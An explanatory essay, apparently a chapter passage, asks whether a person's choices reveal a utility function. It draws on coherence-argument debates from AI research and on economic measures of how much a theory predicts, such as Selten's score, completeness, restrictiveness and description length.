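Suppose the brain is a physical mechanism that someone could in principle describe completely. A program could then use the description to predict what Ruth does next. Another program could do the same for the woman with the ornaments as she circles through her three boxes, because a consistent program can describe an inconsistent person. This argument doesn't rely on Ruth's premise that she acts consistently. The program is possible because her brain can be described, and nothing about utility follows from that.

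Anyone who had the program could turn it into a utility function of sorts. At each moment, they would list the actions open to Ruth, run the program to see which one she takes, and assign 1 to that action and 0 to the others. In an online debate, a defender of applying utility functions to people proposed this construction and pointed out that it adds very little complexity to the original model. The defender thought a single format would be useful for comparing different agents, such as a person and a machine. A critic replied that the extra step adds no information, and that the interesting part is still the original program. For Ruth's purposes the critic is right, because nobody can work out her utilities this way without first finding out what she is going to do.

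### A function that fits any history

Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, has used a general form of this construction in a debate about whether advanced AI systems must pursue goals. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let a be an action. A policy is a complete rule giving what an agent would do in every situation. For any policy, define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

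Someone who follows the policy earns 1 at every step. Nobody can earn more in a single step, so the policy seems to maximise the total.

The function needs a correction if lives can differ in length. Suppose a smoker who keeps to his habits will live another 40 years, earning 40 points at one a year. If he gave up smoking this year, he would lose this year's point but live for 50 years, and he could earn 49 points by following his policy for the rest of them. The function would therefore rank giving up above what he actually does. Awarding no points from his first departure from the policy onwards corrects this, because giving up then earns 0 while smoking still earns 40.

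A simpler version assigns 1 to the entire history that actually happens and 0 to every other. It works equally well for Ruth and for a body twitching on the ground. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, calls such a creature Alex and points out that a utility function can represent Alex as wanting exactly those twitches, in that order, with no interest in what happens afterwards. If a machine that moves at random breaks down halfway through, the function that fits it assigns 1 to the history in which it breaks down at that moment.

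The axioms can't rule this out. Independence and continuity concern gambles, and a single history that has already happened contains none. Ranking the actual history first and all others tied for second satisfies the other two axioms, completeness and transitivity. The last section's proof about menus used the same method, with the menu in place of the history.

The online essay *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that every object in the universe perfectly maximises some utility function of this kind, but objects that such a function can't be used to predict anything. It compares using one to explaining an event by saying "the lady down the street is a witch; she did it". A program could predict a twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. Another program could model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement and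 pick the one with the highest utility, but it would be much longer and no more accurate. The essay proposes that behaviour is aimed at a goal when the most efficient way to predict it is to treat it as the pursuit of a goal. A chess program's behaviour meets this definition because its next move is easier to guess by asking what would help it win than by working through its code.

Shah replied that for many people without technical training, the best way to predict what their laptops will do is to treat them as having goals. The proposal is still a fair test to apply to Ruth. "I have always done what I did" is consistent, but it wouldn't help her friends decide what to cook for her.

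### Places and journeys

One can always find a utility function that ranks a person's actual history highest, yet people's behaviour can still look inconsistent. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, explains this by distinguishing two meanings of "outcome". An outcome can be a state (how the world is at one moment) or a trajectory (the whole course of events).

Ngo's example is similar to the taxi rides described earlier. A traveller pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley and back to San Francisco. If outcomes are places, the traveller's preferences are circular, and they have paid $150 to end up where they started. If outcomes are whole journeys, the traveller has made one choice, to take a round trip instead of staying at home or stopping along the way. A utility function that assigns 1 to the round trip and 0 to every other journey fits that choice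 perfectly. Grace gives a more familiar example, in which someone pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The passenger has spent money and ended up where they started because they wanted a holiday.

People care about how things come about as well as how they end up. Treating outcomes only as states of the world would make circular choices count as circular, but it would leave out some of what people care about. Ngo gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read a book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment may not show whether the author succeeded, since records of earlier readers can disappear or be wrong. Shah suggested a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through, and who would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Ruth's objection to theft is similar,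 because a snapshot of a child eating bread need not show whether anyone stole it. A theory that allowed only preferences over states would therefore exclude one of the desires that made her seem conflicted.

Ngo adds that even preferences over states don't show the traveller to be inconsistent if the states are described in full. The person who returns to San Francisco is a little older and remembers the trip, so they are never in the same state twice, and their three choices never concern the same three options. Most people ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we say that they changed their mind, though strictly the second offer was for an ice cream plus the memory of having refused one. We ignore the memory as a matter of common sense, since no axiom tells us to.

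Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) enlarge outcomes more sparingly. They study people who judge a decision partly by what would have happened under a different one. A doctor anxious to do no harm, for example, might think a patient's death after an operation worse if the patient would have lived without it. Other researchers had doubted that such preferences are coherent and transitive. Koch and colleagues show that maximising expected utility satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms here, provided that an outcome lists what would have happened under every available decision. The doctor has an obvious reason to care about this extra information, but an observer can't see what would have happened without the operation, so the doctor's behaviour alone won't reveal which outcomes the doctor was choosing between.

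### What one life leaves open

Ruth meant her argument to show that she has a utility function over the things she cares about. If we agree on a list of those things and refuse to add dates, menus or whole histories, her record of never having contradicted herself becomes some evidence for that claim, but much weaker evidence than she might think.

Ruth could easily have circular preferences and never find out, because she has faced very few of the relevant choices. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so her billion or so combinations of thirty yes-or-no features make about 580 million billion pairs. If she compared a new pair every second for eighty years, she would get through roughly one pair in 230 million. A circle among three options is even harder to detect, because she has to face all three pairs. With only 100 options, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. If she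 faces a tenth of the pairs, chosen at random, she will face all three choices in only about 160 of those sets.

Some questions nobody asked her, such as whether she would rather go blind or lose her brother, may also have no answer, and her choices at dinner can't provide one.

Repeated choices do provide some information about what an agent values. *A simple toy coherence theorem* considers a policy that sometimes leads to one final state and sometimes to another, although both were within reach each time. If the policy is the best way to achieve whatever the agent values in a final state, the agent must value the two states equally. It follows that if the policy switches between X and Y and also between Y and Z, the agent must value X and Z equally too. Suppose Ruth plays a computer game many times and finishes sometimes as a queen and sometimes as a pirate, when she could have had either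 ending each time. If she plays as well as possible by her own standards, she must value the two endings equally.

However, Ruth lives only once and has only one final state. Even where the theorem applies, switching between two endings doesn't show that she is inconsistent. It only rules out utility functions that rank one above the other, so the more erratically she acts, the more endings she must value equally.

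Any behaviour can be explained by indifference, because a utility function that gives every outcome the same number ranks whatever Ruth did at least as high as her alternatives. Theorists can ban total indifference, but they then have to decide how much is too much. A function with many ties would be suspicious if the value of each outcome were drawn at random from a continuous range, since two values would almost never be exactly equal. But Ruth's values weren't drawn at random, and people really are indifferent about many things, such as which of two identical slices of cake they get.

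Strange beliefs can explain the traveller's behaviour just as well as indifference can. Perhaps the traveller thought, at each stop, that a good job was waiting in the next town. Ngo points out that for any limited stretch of behaviour, there is some set of initial beliefs under which each action was the best available. We can require that the beliefs be reasonable, but people don't agree on what counts as reasonable.

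Even if Ruth had faced every choice and made no odd assumptions, her behaviour might not reveal what she wants. Grace imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are enjoying each other's company. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and each refuses to go where the other wants. From the street, the cars look the same, but the quarrelling couple will probably settle their disagreement and drive off, while the contented couple will stay. Similarly, if Ruth stays in her job because her wish to leave and her fear of leaving are equally strong, she behaves just like someone who loves the job until the wish outweighs the fear.

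According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economists John Hicks and Roy Allen, who argued in 1934 for removing measured quantities of utility from economics, still took people to evaluate their options mentally. On that view, a function that someone fits to Ruth's actions afterwards is not a report of her preferences.

Ngo thinks Grace's appeal to what goes on inside people helps less than it seems to. Grace suggests that an internal state might count as a preference if it tends to produce actions favouring some outcomes over others in a range of circumstances, which again defines preferences by behaviour. Ngo compares utility to health points in computer games, where characters die when their points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that a doctor could find a number of health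 points in a patient's body. This is a good reason not to assume that Ruth's wishes come as numbers. It doesn't undermine the example of the cars, which requires only that a disagreement can exist before anyone acts on it.

### Asking about every gamble

Critics reply that Shah's construction works too easily because it is based on so little of a person's behaviour. Shah agrees that if we knew what someone would do in every possible situation, including choices between gambles, the theory that they maximise expected utility could turn out to be false.

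Suppose we describe three complete lives to Ruth, as a musician, a teacher and an accountant, and she ranks them in that order. She says that the teacher's life is exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of the musician's and a 1/4 chance of the accountant's. Now offer her a coin toss between the teacher's life and the accountant's. As with Bangkok in the holiday example, independence lets her swap the teacher's life for that gamble, which gives her a chance of

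1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8

of being the musician, and otherwise the accountant's life. She must therefore rank the coin toss level with that gamble. If she prefers the coin toss, she doesn't maximise the expected value of any utility function over those lives, even though each life is an entire history. So histories don't make the theory empty by themselves. It becomes empty when we see only one history and have to guess the rest.

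The questions have to be about imagined lives that leave out the moment when Ruth chooses between them. If that moment were included, the teacher's life picked over one gamble would be a different option from the teacher's life picked over another, and we could again assign a utility of 1 to every life in which she chooses as she actually does. So the test needs options that stay the same from one question to the next, and it needs Ruth's honest opinion about lives that nobody can give her.

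This reply makes the hidden utility function a proper hypothesis, but it doesn't help someone who argues from their own behaviour. Ruth has never had to choose between gambles on whole lives, so her claim to act consistently is not evidence of how she would rank them. Evidence from easier gambles, with known odds and small sums of money, indicates that most people depart from expected utility.

### Leaving out what nobody cares about

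Wei Dai suggests distinguishing outcomes only by differences that somebody or something might care about. Under his proposal, two possible histories belong to the same group if nothing that steers the world towards particular results is likely to distinguish between them. A utility function must then give every history in a group the same number.

This deals with the twitching body, which we can suppose moves in some random sequence. Nobody cares whether that sequence occurs or another random one with a few twitches in different places, so histories with either one belong to the same group. No utility function can then rank the sequence that occurred above the other. Similarly, Ruth may not defend her record by claiming to care about the exact second at which she picked up her fork.

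Dai's proposal restores some content to the theory without forbidding the author's thousand-year ambition or the musician's song. But it rules out much less in Ruth's case than in the twitching body's. People care about anniversaries, lucky numbers, who gave them something, and whether they had refused it before. If a difference counts whenever anyone might care about it, then "cake on the thirteenth" and "cake on the fourteenth" are different outcomes, because some people are superstitious about the thirteenth. To find out whether Ruth is consistent, we need to know what she cares about, which was the original question. Ngo also objects that once theorists sort outcomes by what people consider important, the mathematical arguments for consistency no longer apply directly, because importance is not part of the theorems.

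A stricter suggestion from the same debate would let a person care about history only in a regular way. Someone who prefers an hour in one state to an hour in another would also have to prefer ten hours in the first to ten hours in the second. This would stop the function from reversing its ranking with every small movement the person makes. But Ruth might prefer an hour at a party to an hour at home, yet prefer ten hours at home to ten at the party, and nobody would think her confused.

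### Whether circling gets weeded out

We can also rule out strange functions by asking where people's preferences come from. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argues that Shah's construction misses the point of the traditional argument. A creature might prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, strongly enough to pay a penny for each exchange. A trader can then swap its apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple, leaving it with the apple it started with and three cents less. One can always reply that the creature might love histories full of circular trades. Yudkowsky answers that a training process that grades agents on their results would penalise circular strategies, and that the same goes for living things. He thinks this is why organisms mostly behave in daily life as though their desires were ranked.

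Some participants replied that Yudkowsky's argument needs a premise about what the agent cares about. If training or evolution makes agents care about results, then agents that are good at getting results will tend not to waste resources. This is compatible with Shah's claim, which was only that the conclusion doesn't follow from the axioms alone. Others pointed out that a creature could easily defend itself without changing its preferences, for example by learning to refuse the third trade. Ruth may have many defences like this. If she won't swap desserts with strangers, nobody can profit from her, however inconsistent her tastes are.

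The link between violating the axioms and losing money is also weaker than people often suppose. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention losing strategies. The essay contrasts it with Dutch book arguments, which show that if someone's degrees of belief break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can sell them a set of bets that is guaranteed to lose money. Those arguments involve losses, but they constrain beliefs rather than preferences.

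Grace thinks there is still pressure towards consistency. People who notice that their desires conflict have a reason to sort them out, the processes that shape agents may favour consistent ones, and consistent agents may outcompete inconsistent ones. Grace also expects this pressure to push in a particular direction. Suppose someone will trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, depending on how the question comes up. After thinking it over, they are more likely to settle on twelve than to discover a strong desire to get red balls in a particular order, or a strong desire for something unrelated.

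This is a sensible account of how people become less conflicted, but it counts against Ruth's argument in two ways. First, if people need pressure to become consistent, they were not consistent before, and a utility function that fits them afterwards need not have fitted them before. Second, by Grace's own account, the pressure can't be very strong, since humans have been exposed to it for hundreds of thousands of years and still make Allais's choices. Grace mentions that other forces may have pushed the opposite way, because some hypocrisy can be useful to a social animal. So natural selection gives us reason to expect people to be fairly consistent about food and shelter, where waste was harmful, but much less reason to expect Ruth to have a settled view on theft, dessert and her waistline.

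### A counterexample in the first person

Someone has offered the example of a person who is inconsistent, knows it and is content to remain so. If one consistent person would prove that human desires can fit a utility function, this example would prove that they sometimes don't.

The exchange began when a participant in an online forum claimed that only people's stated preferences can be inconsistent, not their real ones. The participant argued that a person weighing the ethics of abortion feels torn because a utility function has positive terms, negative terms and many considerations too unpleasant to examine, and that the conflict would go away if the person examined them. A real inconsistency would be preferring ice cream for everyone to ice cream for oneself, ice cream for oneself to none, and none to ice cream for everyone. The participant considered such preferences nonsense because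 they would leave no best outcome to aim for.

A second participant replied that this argument concerns only transitivity, one of four axioms. This participant agreed that circular preferences seem irrational, but saw good reasons to reject completeness, independence and continuity. The participant reported preferences that violate at least independence and continuity, had defended them for years, and still endorsed them after reflection. No utility function of the required kind can represent such preferences. A third person noted that the ice cream argument shows at most that preferences are consistent if they are well defined. Someone with poorly defined preferences might be unable to decide, which is how the first participant had described feeling torn.

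Another discussion supplied an example of a continuity violation. Someone prefers that chickens survive rather than go extinct, and prefers that their grandmother live rather than die. They would also accept the death of any number of chickens to avoid any probability, however small, of their grandmother's death. Consider three outcomes:

- Best: the grandmother and the chickens all survive.
- Middle: the grandmother survives and the chickens die.
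- Worst: the grandmother dies and the chickens survive.

Continuity fails because no gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good, to this person, as the middle one. If the chance of the best outcome is less than 1, the grandmother might die, so they prefer the middle outcome. If the chance is exactly 1, nobody dies, so they prefer the gamble.

The numbers 3, 2 and 1 match the person's ranking of the three outcomes when there is no risk, so the problem arises only with gambles. The person ranks gambles first by the grandmother's chance of survival, and considers the chickens only to break ties. Ruth's imaginary ranking by weight and then by cake has the same structure, and for the same reason no utility function, whether or not it works by averaging, matches the person's ranking of all the gambles.

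One critic answered that the chickens would never break a tie in the real world. Chickens carry influenza, and flu kills old people, so the fate of every chicken on earth is bound to change the grandmother's chances of survival by some tiny amount. Only her survival would then affect the person's choices, and a function that gives 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies would fit everything they would ever do. The critic added that if the person would accept a risk to her of up to one in ten million to save the chickens, an ordinary function would fit that too, with 10,000,000 points for the grandmother and 1 for the chickens. The person would not accept that risk, and replied that they will care about chickens once their grandmother is dead, and that people can't base decisions on probabilities too small to calculate. Another critic objected that even after her death, a person with these preferences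 would have to neglect the chickens for any chance, however small, of bringing her back.

The critics have shown that the preference would be odd to live by, and perhaps that the person doesn't really live by it. The person admitted that they would not give up unlimited sums of money to avoid every tiny risk to their grandmother. Suppose, then, that there is some tiny risk they wouldn't pay £1,000 to remove, and that they would pay £1,000 to save all the world's chickens. Consider:

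- X: the chickens survive, the grandmother runs the tiny risk, and the person keeps the £1,000.
- Y: the chickens die, the grandmother is safe, and the person keeps the £1,000.
- Z: the chickens survive, the grandmother is safe, and the person pays the £1,000.

They prefer X to Z, because removing the risk isn't worth £1,000 to them. They prefer Z to Y, because the chickens are worth £1,000 to them. But by their rule about grandmothers and chickens, they prefer Y to X. Their preferences are therefore circular, which they would presumably want to correct. This makes the example less convincing as a considered position, but it doesn't support the view that a utility function lay behind their preferences, since no utility function can represent circular preferences.

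A person's claim to violate independence may be easier to defend. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that a person can give up the axiom without becoming irrational or open to exploitation, and that several established alternatives to expected utility do without it. In ergodicity economics, one of the alternatives it favours, the value of a gamble depends on how a person's wealth changes over time. Suppose a coin toss either raises someone's wealth by 50 per cent or cuts it by 40 per cent. The average result is a gain of 5 per cent, but one win and one loss leave them with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what they had. So a person can have a reason other than confusion for turning down a long run of such tosses.

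In the original exchange, the defender of hidden consistency asked for a hard example, and the other participant asked what would count as one. The defender expected that any example would either rest on deeper, consistent values or have implications the participant would reject on seeing them. On this view, reflection corrects hasty statements, such as Ruth's claim that nobody should ever steal, without changing what people want. The participant replied that reflection had produced the opposite result in their own case, and asked how much more reflection would be enough.

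The defender had no good answer to that. A single genuine violation shows that a person's preferences don't satisfy the axioms, whereas Ruth's claim to satisfy them covers every choice she could face, and she will face almost none of those choices. Neither Ruth nor the participant can settle the matter by introspection, and the participant may be wrong about what they would do. But if the defender treats every violation only as a sign that the person hasn't reflected long enough, then no behaviour or testimony could show that someone lacks a utility function, and Ruth's good record can't be evidence that she has one.

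## When a complicated function explains and when it only records

Ruth's utility function could have separate entries for birthdays, good manners and the time since lunch, and still describe what she wants. But if her defenders keep adding entries, they will eventually have a list of everything she did. To tell how close a function is to being such a list, we need to know how many other ways of behaving it would have fitted equally well.

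### Counting patterns of choice

Suppose a café sells cake, fruit and yoghurt, and Ruth picks exactly one item from every possible menu of two or more of them. There are three menus with two items and one with three, so she could choose in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways. Only six of these ways fit a strict ranking (one without ties), because three items can be ranked in only six ways and each ranking determines all four choices.

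The numbers grow quickly as the café adds items:

| Items | Possible patterns of choice | Patterns that fit a strict ranking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 6 | 1 in 4 |
| 4 | 20,736 | 24 | 1 in 864 |
| 5 | about 310 billion | 120 | 1 in 2.6 billion |

If Ruth's choices from every menu that can be made from five items fit a ranking, this is very unlikely to be luck. But the shares in the table assume that cake is the same option on every menu. If a theorist can treat "cake from this menu" as a different option each time, all 20,736 patterns for four items fit some utility function, so Ruth's choices would fit one whatever she picked.

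A single redescription weakens the theory much less. Suppose the fourth item is cheese, and the theorist splits only the cake, into cake when yoghurt is on the menu and cake when it isn't. There are six ways to rank fruit, yoghurt and cheese. The first kind of cake only appears alongside yoghurt, so if Ruth ranks it below yoghurt, she never picks it, however far below it comes. If yoghurt ranks first among the three, this cake can go above or below it, giving two patterns. If yoghurt ranks second there are three, and if it ranks last there are four. Yoghurt holds each place in two of the six rankings, so there are 2 × (2 + 3 + 4) = 18 patterns so far. The second kind of cake only competes with fruit and cheese, so it can come above both, between them or below both. That makes 18 × 3 = 54 patterns, or 1 in 384 of those possible, so a defender who makes this one exception for Ruth still rules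 out nearly all the ways she could choose.

### Subtracting the room for error

A theory that allows more patterns will be right more often, so a fair score has to charge for the extra patterns. Selten (1989), in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, examines a score that the economist Reinhard Selten had proposed with a colleague in 1983:

m = r − a.

Here r is the hit rate, the share of observations that the theory predicts correctly, and a is the area, the share of all possible outcomes that the theory allows. If everyone in a group chooses among three items in a way that fits some ranking, the theory that people have rankings scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. With four items it would score 0.999. If the theorist may treat the same item as a different option on each menu, the hit rate and the area are both always 1, so the score is 0.

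Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, explains the problem with dividing by the area instead of subtracting it. To maximise r/a, a theorist should predict only the single most likely outcome. To maximise another formula, (r − a)/(1 − a), the theorist should allow everything except the least likely outcome. With r − a, the best theory allows exactly those outcomes that are more likely than average.

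Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, apply Selten's score to shoppers. They observe that when purchases pass a consistency test, this could be a triumph for economic theory or a sign that almost anything would have passed. In simulations for the Berkeley experiment, about a fifth of random choosers passed when they made only ten choices. A group of real people who all passed that test would score about 0.8, and a group in which a fifth passed would score about zero.

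The score is seriously limited because it counts only exact matches. A formula with a few adjustable numbers can exactly match so small a share of all possible data that its area is zero, even if it comes very close to matching the rest. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) adds that two models can have the same area although only one captures a clear regularity.

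### Completeness and restrictiveness

People never behave in a perfectly predictable way, so it is hard to know whether a theory's errors are its own fault. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, compare a theory with the best prediction anyone could make from the same information. They define

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − smallest possible error).

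The naive error comes from a simple rule of thumb. The estimate of the smallest possible error comes from a lookup table that lists every question in the experiment with people's average answer.

Their data on risk came from 179 students in Zurich, who put a price on 50 gambles by naming the smallest sure sum they would take instead. The naive rule was that people price a gamble at its average winnings. One rival was expected utility with a single adjustable number. Another was cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992. It values a gamble between x, with probability p, and y at

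w(p)v(x) + (1 − w(p))v(y),

where v is the value of money, with separate curves for gains and losses, and w is the weight people give to a probability. In the version that fitted the students best, an even chance got a weight of only a third, while a 5 per cent chance got a weight of almost 10 per cent.

| Prediction rule | Average squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average winnings | 103.81 | 0% |
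| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

The figure for expected utility is probably too low. As printed, the paper's formula predicts a price of px^α + (1 − p)y^α, which is an amount of utility, not money. With α at 0.5, it would predict that people price a certain 100 francs at 10 francs. If the economists used this formula, α had to stay close to 1, where expected utility is almost the same as the naive rule, and the fitted value was indeed 0.98.

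Completeness also depends on which questions a theory is tested on. A standard model of how people play unfamiliar games was 68 per cent complete on one set of games and 97 per cent complete on another. The only rule certain to score 100 per cent is the lookup table, which makes no prediction about a fifty-first gamble. A high score alone therefore can't show that a theory explains people's choices.

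To see whether prospect theory was succeeding because it was right or because it could fit anything, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, tested it on people who didn't exist. They generated 100 random sets of prices for the 25 Zurich gambles that involved only gains, requiring only that each price lie between the two prizes and that a plainly better gamble never get a lower price. They then fitted the theory to each set. Its restrictiveness is the average of

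error of the best fit / error of the naive rule.

A theory that can fit anything scores 0, and one that does no better than the naive rule on random data scores 1. They compared four versions, with different numbers left adjustable:

| What can be adjusted | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Value of money and two features of the weights | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Two features of the weights | 0.91 | 0.49 |
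| Value of money and one feature of the weights | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Value of money only (expected utility) | 0.18 | 0.81 |

The full version achieved 71 per cent of the possible improvement on random prices, against 95 per cent on real ones, so much of its success, but not all, came from flexibility. Its restrictiveness rose to 0.50 on gambles with three prizes. Removing the curve for the value of money lowers completeness by only four points and makes the theory much more restrictive, so the weights seem to account for most of the fit. But the two measures can't determine whether the second row of the table is better than the first, because they don't specify how much loss of fit a gain in restrictiveness would justify.

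Another approach is to test the theories without fitting them to the data. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, takes the likely range of each adjustable number from earlier research and uses it to predict the Zurich prices. Prospect theory kept 66 per cent of the completeness it has when fitted, expected utility kept 85 per cent, and a theory of disappointment kept 3 per cent. Disappointment can account for Allais's choices if a theorist picks suitable numbers afterwards, but the numbers in the literature were nearly useless for predicting what these students would say. Einsiedler also finds that the formulas themselves exclude little conceivable behaviour, and that most of the restriction comes from the numbers. Someone who says only that Ruth has "a utility function with a term for disappointment" has therefore not yet claimed much.

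### The length of a description

Fit and flexibility can be measured in the same unit by asking how long it takes to describe someone's choices. Suppose Ruth has chosen one dessert from each of the 26 menus of two or more that can be made from five desserts, and a friend wants to learn every choice by asking yes-or-no questions. About 310 billion patterns are possible, so the friend needs 39 questions. If Ruth's choices fit a strict ranking, only 120 patterns are possible, and seven questions are enough.

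Now suppose her choices fit a ranking except on one menu. It takes five questions to find out how many exceptions there are, five more to identify the menu and two to find out what she took from it. The total is 19, still far below the 39 needed to go through the menus one by one. Each further exception adds seven questions, so three exceptions bring the total to 33 and four bring it to 40, which is more than going menu by menu. With better questions, the ranking could still save effort with another exception or two, but with enough exceptions it saves none.

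This gives a rough limit on how complicated a utility function may become. A complication is worth adding if it is shorter than the corrections it replaces. If Ruth avoids cake in all four exceptions because yoghurt is on the menu, one remark about yoghurt replaces four separate corrections. If the exceptions have nothing in common, each needs its own entry, and the function is turning into a lookup table.

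Statisticians call this approach minimum description length. Cueva uses it to build a rival to Selten's score. If I is the number of possible patterns and Ã is the number the theory allows (plus a fraction to cover misses), the share of the description that the theory saves is

g = r − log Ã / log I.

If everyone fits a ranking, Cueva's score is 0.40 for three items and 0.68 for four. If the theorist splits options by menu, both Cueva's score and Selten's are 0. The two scores can disagree about a theory that is often wrong. With three items and only half the group fitting a ranking, Selten's score is 0.25, but Cueva's is −0.10, because describing the misses takes more space than the hits save. Cueva finds a real case in an experiment on cooperation. The best theory that simply listed the allowed choices did better than chance by Selten's score but did not compress the data, whereas versions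 that allowed for random errors did.

Counting a function's adjustable numbers can be a badly misleading way to judge its complexity. Cueva simulated people who followed either expected utility or a theory that distorts the probabilities but not the amounts of money. Both theories had two adjustable numbers. When the simulated people followed expected utility, the usual statistical criteria, which count those numbers, identified the right theory only 48 per cent of the time, because the other theory was flexible enough to imitate it. Description length identified the right one 99 per cent of the time. When Cueva applied description length to the Zurich data, simple versions of probability weighting scored better than fuller versions of prospect theory, which agrees with the comparison of completeness and restrictiveness.

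### Several rankings in one person

Perhaps Ruth has a few rankings and uses different ones on different occasions. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, explain a pattern of choice with a set of strict rankings. Whatever the person picks from a menu must be the best item on it according to at least one ranking in the set. They propose counting the fewest rankings that can explain the pattern. If one ranking is enough, the person is rational in the economist's usual sense. The more rankings a pattern needs, the less meaningful the explanation is.

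Some moral conflicts take exactly two rankings to describe. Suppose Ruth does the most generous thing available unless it would cost her too much, in which case she does whatever is best for her. If she can give £10 or nothing, she gives £10. If she can also give £1,000, the most generous option is too expensive, so she gives nothing. No single ranking fits both choices, because it would have to put £10 above nothing and nothing above £10.

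Now suppose Ruth follows a very similar rule. She does the most generous thing available if it is generous enough to be worth doing, and otherwise does what she likes best. We can rank all her options in one list, with the sufficiently generous acts at the top, ordered by generosity, and the rest below, ordered by how much she likes them. Her choices therefore fit a single utility function, even though she has two motives and a rule for switching between them.

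If a theorist can add rankings freely, they will fit anyone. Kalai and colleagues prove that for N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough. Suppose there are four desserts, and Ruth takes fruit when all four are available. Pick one that she didn't take, say cheese, and write three rankings:

- cake first, cheese second
- fruit first, cheese second
- yoghurt first, cheese second

The order of the rest doesn't matter. When Ruth picks cake, fruit or yoghurt, the ranking that puts it first explains her choice. When she picks cheese, at least one other dessert must be missing, because she takes fruit from the full menu. Cheese is then the best available dessert in a ranking that puts a missing dessert first. So three moods can explain all 20,736 patterns, provided nobody has to say in advance which mood Ruth will be in.

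As the number of options grows, the share of patterns that need the full N − 1 rankings approaches 100 per cent. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022) objects that the count therefore distinguishes poorly between patterns. The count can also be a poor guide to how simple someone's choices are. A guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake needs three rankings for eight slices and ten for a thousand, although the rule is short and the same in both cases. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is crude, and that an explanation with two rankings is appealing partly because it is easy to say when each applies.

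We can keep one utility function instead of adding rankings, and measure what it leaves out. Suppose the woman with the ornaments would pay 4p to swap box B for box A, 4p to swap C for B, and 1p to swap A for C. If we give A, B and C utilities of 2, 1 and 0, in pence, the function predicts that she would pay 1p for each of the first two swaps and want 2p in compensation for the third. She would pay 3p more than predicted each time. Her preferences are the sum of a modest ranking and a strong circular tendency. Any set of such payments can be split into these two parts in exactly one way. If she would pay the same for all three swaps, the best utility function gives the boxes equal numbers and explains none of her payments.

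### What the best predictors look like

With enough data, a computer can look for patterns that no theorist thought of. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* notes that machine-learning algorithms generally achieve high completeness because they are flexible. But this flexibility gains little for simple gambles. On the Zurich data, no rule based only on the prizes and their probabilities could improve much on prospect theory.

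In 2021 the cognitive scientist Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, on people's choices in almost 10,000 pairs of gambles. The networks predicted best when a gamble's value could depend on the gamble it was paired with. Such a model assigns no fixed number to each gamble, so it contains no utility function over gambles. One could restore a utility function by treating the same gamble as a different option in each pair. This would explain more than splitting options by menu, because the network learned a general rule and could predict choices in pairs it was not trained on. But the same gamble could then have a different utility for the same person in each choice.

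In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues trained a large language model, called Centaur, on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in nearly every experiment. Critics replied that predicting people's answers is different from explaining them, and pointed out that Centaur could recall far longer strings of digits than any human. Centaur shows that researchers can build a very good predictor of human choice without specifying a utility function, but its success doesn't reveal whether any of the 70 billion adjustable numbers in the model it is built on act as one.

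### Whether the simplest function would be informative

In an online debate about whether people have utility functions, one participant argued that some function can always fit a person's behaviour, if necessary by including "a strong preference for sneezing at 3:15:03pm". A critic replied that such a function predicts nothing.

The defender agreed that such functions are useless but thought we could easily avoid them by starting with a strong bias towards simple functions, halving a function's weight for every extra bit in the shortest program that computes it. The function about sneezing has a separate entry for every sneeze, so its weight would be negligible next to that of a function on which the person wants to be healthy. The critic asked how anyone could know that the simplest function that fits a person wouldn't look like the one about sneezing. The defender had no theorem to show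 this, but had observed that people mostly do things for reasons others can understand, and said their behaviour would look random if they didn't.

Another participant explained that a good utility function would let us predict choices we haven't observed. Suppose Ruth lives in a town with a thousand street corners. If she is walking to a particular bakery, we can infer this from a few of her walks and then predict her turns at corners where we have never seen her. Without a destination, we would have to watch her at all thousand. The defender pointed out that Ruth's surroundings include clocks, so her utility function could still vary with the time of day. That is true, but if her destination could change every minute, we would again have to watch her at every corner.

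The defender is right that a preference for simplicity rules out the worst functions, but utility functions should also be compared with other kinds of description. A second critic likened them to the crystal spheres astronomers once used to explain the planets' motion. Enough spheres can reproduce any orbit, and the critic thought that it similarly takes more information to predict a person with a utility function than with a list of their interests and what they will tolerate. The reply was that a chess computer also has conflicting aims, such as advancing a pawn and protecting its king, yet its programmers can still assign a number to every position.

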